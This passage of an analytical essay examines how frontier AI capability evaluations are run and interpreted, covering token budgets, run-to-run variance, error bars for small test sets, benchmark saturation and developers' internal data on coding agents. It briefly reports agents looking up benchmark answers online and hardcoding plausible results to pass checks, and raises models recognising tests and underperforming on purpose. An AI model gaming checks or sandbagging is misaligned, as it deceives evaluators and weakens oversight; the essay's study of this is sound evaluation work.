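| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

HealthBench is the clearest case of a test where more tokens don't help, because its budget rose more than 600-fold. The two software budgets less than doubled, so their small gains are weak evidence of what a much larger increase would do. Kapoor and colleagues also found that extra reasoning did not help in 21 of 36 comparisons between higher and lower reasoning settings.

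Scores also depend on the feedback the agent gets. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it was not. A hacker usually gets that kind of feedback because an attack visibly works or fails, but someone asking about a laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks whether it worked.

A tester can use the same token budget for one long attempt or several short ones. Short attempts work best on self-contained questions. On The Last Ones, ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would presumably all have failed, whereas one attempt of 100 million might have succeeded.

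To find an efficient budget, Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and three succeed, each success costs about $33. This figure is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that have already gone wrong. It also gives a rough idea of what an attack would cost, though a tester looking for the limit of a model's ability may need a larger budget than the one with the lowest cost per success.

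### What to report with a score

Anyone reporting a score should state at least the model's exact version, the scaffold, the budget, the number of runs and whether the figure is an average or the best run. An adequate statement would be that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in a standard scaffold with 100 million tokens per attempt, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of 32 steps. The version matters because a later one did better. The score should also be reported with whether the agent could submit more than one answer and whether it was told if an answer was right.

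The shaded bands on the AI Security Institute's graph for The Last Ones run from the worst attempt to the best. These bands tend to widen with more runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows, so they don't show how precisely the institute knows the average. The number of runs also changes along some of the lines. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million.

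### Where the variation comes from

The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds and ran the whole benchmark ten times for each setup. Depending on the setup, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. A gain of two or three points from a single run could therefore be chance.

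Repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small early differences led to different approaches. Setting the temperature (how randomly a model chooses its words) to zero did not make the runs identical. It also cut one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% in the same scaffold, so it changed the ability the researchers were measuring. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists other causes of variation, including ambiguous instructions, tool errors and delays in the test environment.

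Results usually vary more between tasks than between repeated runs of the same task. GPT-5 got the same result on every run for about two-thirds of METR's tasks near its time horizon, so a different selection of tasks could change its score a lot, no matter how many times METR ran each one.

The scaffold adds variation of its own. When METR moved from its own testing software to AISI's, o3's time horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only the drop for o3 was backed by a statistically significant difference in task scores. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined the effect across 22 benchmarks, using the ratio

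reliability = *S* / (*S* + *N*),

where *S* is the variation due to lasting differences between the things being ranked and *N* is the variation that could reorder them by chance. Rankings of particular pairings of model and scaffold had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. For rankings of the models themselves, it was only 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the uncertainty came largely from having tried so few scaffolds. Many of the benchmarks had only two or three, which also makes the estimates rough. But a developer who wants to rule out a capability is making a claim about the model in any scaffold an attacker might build, so testing one scaffold thoroughly is not enough.

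Repeating a run doesn't average out scoring faults, so more runs would only make a wrong score look more precise. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search agents' transcripts and found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the checks. One benchmark's official scaffold contained examples from the test. Faults can also lower scores. In three benchmarks, agents had met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed.

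### Why ten runs are not ten tasks

Suppose a tester runs an agent *k* times on each of *m* unrelated tasks and wants to know how it would do on tasks of that kind in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the error into two parts, which give

standard error = √((*T* + *R*/*k*) / *m*),

where *T* is the variance in the agent's true success rate from task to task, and *R* is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second part. More tasks shrink both.

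In Miller's example, the agent's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so *T* is 1/12 and *R* is 1/6. With a total of 200 runs, ten runs on each of 20 tasks give a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, while one run on each of 200 tasks gives 3.5. Even unlimited runs on the 20 tasks would only reduce the error to 6.5 points. METR's six runs per task seem sensible by this measure, since they would remove five-sixths of the variance that repetition can remove.

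Runs of the same task tend to give similar results, so statisticians treat them as a cluster. If *r* is the correlation between two runs in a cluster of *k*, the variance of the average score is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the results were unrelated. In the example *r* is 1/3, so with ten runs the variance is four times as large and the interval twice as wide. Ten runs of each task then give only as much precision as running 2.5 times as many tasks once each.

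In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated an agent that made 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and succeeded 48% of the time. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

Tasks can also form clusters, such as several hacking puzzles that rely on the same trick. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error. METR accounts for clusters by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs at random and recalculating the horizon each time. Its January 2026 interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to more than 12 hours. The upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times before METR doubled its number of long tasks.

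A tester who only wants the success rate on one fixed set of tasks can leave variation between tasks out of the error bars. The tester can therefore use ten attempts at The Last Ones to estimate how often a model finishes that cyber range, but not how it would do on other networks.

### Intervals for ten attempts

The usual 95% interval is the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which works for large question sets such as WMDP. With few attempts it is usually too narrow, and when every attempt fails it has no width at all, as if the tester were certain that the model could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval instead:

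(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The extra terms pull the estimate towards 50% and keep the interval from collapsing.

| Result | Usual interval (%) | Wilson interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 28 |
| 3 of 10 | 2 to 58 | 11 to 60 |
| 6 of 10 | 30 to 90 | 31 to 83 |
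| 12 of 12 | 100 to 100 | 76 to 100 |
| 30 of 100 | 21 to 39 | 22 to 40 |

The first row matters most for ruling out a capability. A tester who only needs an upper limit can find the success rate *q* at which a model would fail all ten attempts 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *q*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives *q* ≈ 26%, so a model that fails all ten attempts might still succeed about a quarter of the time over many more attempts.

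The earlier version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later version in 6 of 10. If both had the same true success rate, the probability of a gap at least that large would be 0.37 under a two-sided Fisher's exact test, so the gap could easily be chance. But this test is conservative with small samples, and a lack of significance doesn't show that the versions are equal. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation. Here, if every success rate is treated as equally likely at the start, it gives about a 90% probability that the later version is better. It is fair to conclude from both results that the later version is probably better, but by an unknown amount.

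If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of a significant result. For a coding task, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimated that detecting one model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and that telling similar agents apart would take 39 to 113. This many runs is affordable even for some long tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run of Zero Energy cost $168, so 42 such runs would cost about $7,000.

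### Advice for small test sets

Miller recommends running two models on the same tasks and analysing the difference on each task, because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. The standard error of the difference is √(*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*), where *a* and *b* are the two models' standard errors and *r* is the correlation between their scores. If both standard errors are 5 points, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 points when *r* is 0 and 5 points when *r* is 0.5. Miller also advises calculating in advance whether a test is large enough to detect the difference that matters.

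Bowyer and colleagues accept most of this advice but reject Miller's usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals from 100 independent questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. When questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters was accurate at every sample size they tried. Their case is persuasive for agentic tests, which often have fewer than 100 tasks, and the better methods take only a few lines of code. Milletarì and Kundu's 2026 work still uses standard errors but adds formulas for success over several attempts. They warn that the calculated error is zero when every run fails, even though the true success rate may be above zero.

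### Average success or success in *k* tries

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. At 30% per attempt, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success and a 0.2% chance of five successes. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with success rates of 11% to 60% per attempt, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be from 43% to 99%.

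A tester has to make this calculation for each task and then average the results. An agent with a 50% average might have an even chance on every task, and would then solve about 97% of them within five attempts. Or it might always pass half the tasks and always fail the rest, so extra attempts would not raise its score.

Real agents fall in between. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of them at least once in 20 attempts but only 17.6% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, solving 47.5% all 20 times, so the best model depends on the measure.

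For a dangerous capability, the choice of measure should depend on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws can try thousands of times in private and use a program to confirm any success, so the right measure is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, with *k* set by the attacker's likely budget. An intruder in a monitored network may be caught after one mistake, so the average success rate of a single attempt is more relevant. The average also suits a novice in a laboratory, who may spend weeks on each attempt and can't tell which of several answers is correct. Success on every attempt matters more to a company that relies on an agent for its defence.

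There is also a case for ignoring success rates. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats at least one success in a large number of attempts as evidence that a model can solve a task. That seems right for a task like a network attack, which nobody completes by a lucky guess, provided someone has read the transcript and ruled out a leaked answer or a scoring fault. But one success doesn't show how often the model would succeed or whether it could attack a different network.

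*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* uses a stricter rule and counts a task as solvable only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. This excludes flukes, but it would miss most rare abilities. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 41% chance of at least one success in five runs, but only an 8% chance of two or more. Counting a single success and checking it by hand is safer for ruling out a capability.

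No number of failures can prove that a model is unable to do a task. To show with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success. At $10 per attempt, that costs $3,000 for one task and about $213,000 for a suite of 71.

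## Whether harder tests kept pace, and what a result can support

Such calculations are useful only while models still fail the test. By late 2026 the leading models passed many of the tests in use, and people who followed the field closely disagreed about how much that mattered. Some thought developers could still judge a model by combining harder tests with other evidence. Others thought the tests had fallen too far behind to rule out a dangerous ability. Some critics also thought that even the harder tests exaggerated what models could do in real work.

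### New tests and other evidence

The case for renewing tests is strongest when the aim is to follow a trend. The UK's AISI has tested models since November 2023 and publishes the results as trends across many models. Testers can continue a trend after replacing a test by running some of the same models on both the old and new suites, as METR did when it revised its tasks in January 2026.

Renewing the tests has also gone better than some insiders expected. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in early 2026 that her colleagues might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure models through the end of the year. They had created such tasks by November, although most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Kinniment and colleagues' title for the results describes capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

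Developers can also act before testing is complete. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure research environments because there was preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Almost four months later, AISI announced that Astra had solved its hardest cyber range, a result it considered consistent with OpenAI's judgement.

These examples suggest that testers can still tell when a model has gained an ability. They are weaker evidence that testers can show a model lacks one, which a developer needs to show if it wants to leave its safeguards as they are.

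### Tests that fell behind

Much of the evidence for the pessimistic view comes from developers. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests were becoming less able to rule out danger in biology and AI research, and that Mythos Preview had mostly saturated its cyber benchmarks. The same year, OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Axios quoted in July, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." David Slater of Armadin told Axios he thought existing tests covered only the most basic hacking skills, and that the field was very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. If he is right, even a test that models still fail may reveal little about the danger. Slater has an interest in saying this because his company sells AI-driven security testing, but AISI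 also conceded that its first ranges lacked active defenders.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it has become to follow progress. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks then in METR's suite with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once in six runs and four every time. Cotra decided that her forecast had been much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

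METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the forecast she had abandoned. But METR measured it on a different suite, so it doesn't show whether models improved less than she came to expect or the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length. The old suite could not have measured a 27-hour horizon reliably.

Cotra sees one advantage in time horizons when models have nearly mastered a test. As a model approaches 100% on an ordinary test, the error bar on its score shrinks, whereas the error bar on its horizon grows. The interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours. Such a wide interval better reflects how little the testers know, but it also means that nobody could have used the result to rule out a horizon of 60 hours.

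Cotra also questions whether very long tasks are a different kind of challenge. A team can divide a month-long project into parts, which it can't usefully do with a one-hour debugging job. If agents could divide projects this way, a model that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this would work fully, because dividing up a large project is itself difficult. Still, the possibility is a reason not to wait for a model to pass a two-month test before treating it as capable of work that long.

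Most knowledge tests and short hacking puzzles have not kept pace with models, as the pessimists say, but models still fall short of the top scores on some harder tests. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved none of the Elite challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote two papers that clearly merited rejection.

### How often agents finish real research tasks

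The criticism that tests flatter models draws on data from AI companies' own work. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published figures on tasks that its researchers had delegated to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without human intervention:

| Delegated tasks | March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) | 1 August to 18 October 2026 (%) |
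|---|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23 | 46 | – |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13 | 35 | – |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | – | 79 |
| Writing code for model inference and serving | – | – | 25 |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) treats the 25% result on this code as a weakness in core software engineering, which seems too broad a conclusion to draw from one specialised kind of code. The spread in results still shows that an average success rate is a poor guide to performance on any particular job.

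OpenAI had described how it measured success in a report that September. It used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded, and grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and left off its graph any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The data covered most use of coding agents in the research organisation, including by people who managed projects or built infrastructure. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison.

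If a third of the tasks had no clear outcome and were left out, a reported rate of 46% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 64%. Messy work is probably harder to classify, so the omitted tasks may be the ones on which agents do worst.

The rise since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautioned, researchers may have changed what they delegated. For example, if an agent always completed 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-code tasks, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of its work would raise its overall success rate from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agent. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length.

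Counting only unaided successes sets a high standard. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention. If the same share held in March, the 13% success rate would be more than 26% with aided successes included. Unaided success is the right measure for a threshold about replacing researchers, but success with help also matters for a threshold about speeding them up.

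### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons and compared these with the companies' internal results, using an 80% success rate throughout. For matching models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

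Naam thinks that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them, and that real work, even in software, is much messier. He also says that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He doesn't accuse METR of carelessness.

In another comparison, Naam puts the converted horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The gap is four times as large here as for matching models, so its size depends heavily on the comparison used.

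METR's formula gives a rough check on these numbers. Placing OpenAI's two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and drawing METR's curve through the two success rates gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon agrees fairly well with Naam's figure and hardly grew in seven months. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not drastically slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. The 50% horizon was about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, a much smaller gap than those Naam reports. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on choosing an 80% success rate. The 80% figures are also fragile, because they extrapolate the curve far below the two-hour tasks it is based on. Changing each October success rate by one percentage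 point could put the 80% horizon anywhere from 9 to 25 minutes.

Naam lists three objections to his argument: the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

Impossible tasks, such as repairing a bug that doesn't exist or using data the agent can't reach, could greatly shorten an agent's measured 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier for METR's curve, its 80% horizon would be about a fifth as long. If 20% were impossible, no agent could exceed 80%. Such a ceiling would also explain why the 50% horizon rose while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The tasks that METR has timed people completing can't be impossible, but for most of its longest tasks, METR has only estimated how long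 people would take.

METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times people with little prior knowledge of a project. When such people repaired METR's own software, they took at least five times as long as its regular maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a two-hour task at OpenAI might count as ten hours or more on METR's scale. Fivefold differences from context and from impossible tasks would together account for most of Naam's 33-fold gap. Both factors are guesses, and METR's usual tasks need less context than those repairs did.

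Anthropic has published less detailed data, so it is harder to assess whether the company is far ahead. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's unaided success rate.

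Naam's argument is stronger against people who read METR's graph as a forecast of office work than against METR's own claims. METR says its horizons don't apply to all intellectual tasks, and expects horizons for economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. But a company that saw a 27-hour horizon and expected its agents to do three days of ordinary research would be disappointed.

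The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds that delegating tasks to AI doesn't necessarily speed up research. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet he says they release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users is still unclear. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task. People would be left with the poorly defined work between those tasks, which would then limit the pace of progress. His argument doesn't depend on agents' current weakness at open-ended research, which he thinks they might soon overcome.

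These criticisms are weaker when applied to misuse. OpenAI's agents had to attempt whatever tasks researchers gave them, whereas an attacker can choose tasks that suit a model and discard the failures. Tests that overstate what models can do are also more likely to cause a false alarm than to miss a danger.

### What evaluators use once a model passes

When a model passes a test, the most cautious response is to assume that it has reached the threshold and add the safeguards. Anthropic did this in biology in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with Astra. This avoids waiting for proof, but it protects people only if the safeguards work. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while its use for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restriction contained the model that worried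 OpenAI without slowing the research much overall. That is acceptable when the danger is hacking, but it would not help much if the danger were the pace of research. Assuming that a model has reached the threshold is also much more disruptive where a developer has promised to stop development at that point.

Staff surveys are easy to run and can cover work that no benchmark includes. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would instead give up 30% of the team's computing power. These answers show how much researchers value agents, but nobody had to make the trade. They also don't show whether an agent could replace a researcher, and METR had already judged the small staff survey in Anthropic's February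 report to be weak evidence.

Interviews let experts explain their judgement. OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. A benchmark would probably have missed that change. But experts can misjudge models, as Cotra's revisions suggest, and a developer's employees have a stake in the conclusion.

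Usage data don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they measure activity. In October OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, but that total includes any time spent on bad ideas. Median use was worth $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices, 62% more than in September, though EconoTimes notes that a switch to more expensive models could account for part of the rise. Anthropic's index of how much work Claude leads is meant to measure the contribution more directly, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so errors in the model's judgement could distort the evidence about its ability.

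Outside reviewers can check a developer's reasoning and see evidence that the public can't. METR's examination of Anthropic is the fullest example, but it was slow, heavily redacted, and not a controlled experiment. Reviewers also need the developer's permission, so the company with the most to hide could refuse.

All these substitutes matter more if models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of the same name, addresses this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

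### Judging a claim that a model is below a threshold

A reader can examine such a claim in six steps:

1. Find the exact wording of the threshold and decide what result would show that the model had reached it.
2. Look for something relevant that the model failed to do, since a high score can't rule out an ability.
3. Check whether the tester gave the model enough tools, tokens and attempts, and switched off any safeguards that would make it refuse.
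4. Check whom or what the developer compared it with, and under what conditions.
5. Work out the highest level of ability that the data allow, including the effect of few tasks or few runs.
6. Find out who else examined the evidence, and whether the model, its tools or its use have changed since.

Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but did find that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

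The threshold is vague because Google's current framework gives no figure for substantial acceleration. If Argon had made Google's research 30% faster, a reader could not tell whether it had reached the threshold. The framework also counts only acceleration that has already happened, so the claim gives little warning of what the model might do once researchers learn to use it better.

Naam's ratios imply that Google's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes, which is some evidence of failure. This evidence comes from real work, so it measures the activity of interest directly. But a success rate per task doesn't measure speed. Agents that often fail could still accelerate research if their failures waste little time and are easy to spot.

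Elicitation is less of a worry here than in a test of misuse, because Google has a strong incentive to get as much research as possible out of its own model. It is harder to show that research has not accelerated, because that requires a reliable measure of its earlier pace. Even after weeks of privileged access, METR's reasonable estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. A company that measured its own pace with similar precision could rule out a fivefold speed-up but not a modest one.

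Google's report has separate sections on independent testing for its three misuse risks (weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), but none for its assessment of AI research. The claim that Argon had not taken over Google's research by October 2026 is well supported, but the claim that it had not significantly accelerated that research rests much more on Google's own judgement. Google would need to reassess the second claim when it releases a stronger model or its researchers start delegating larger parts of their work.
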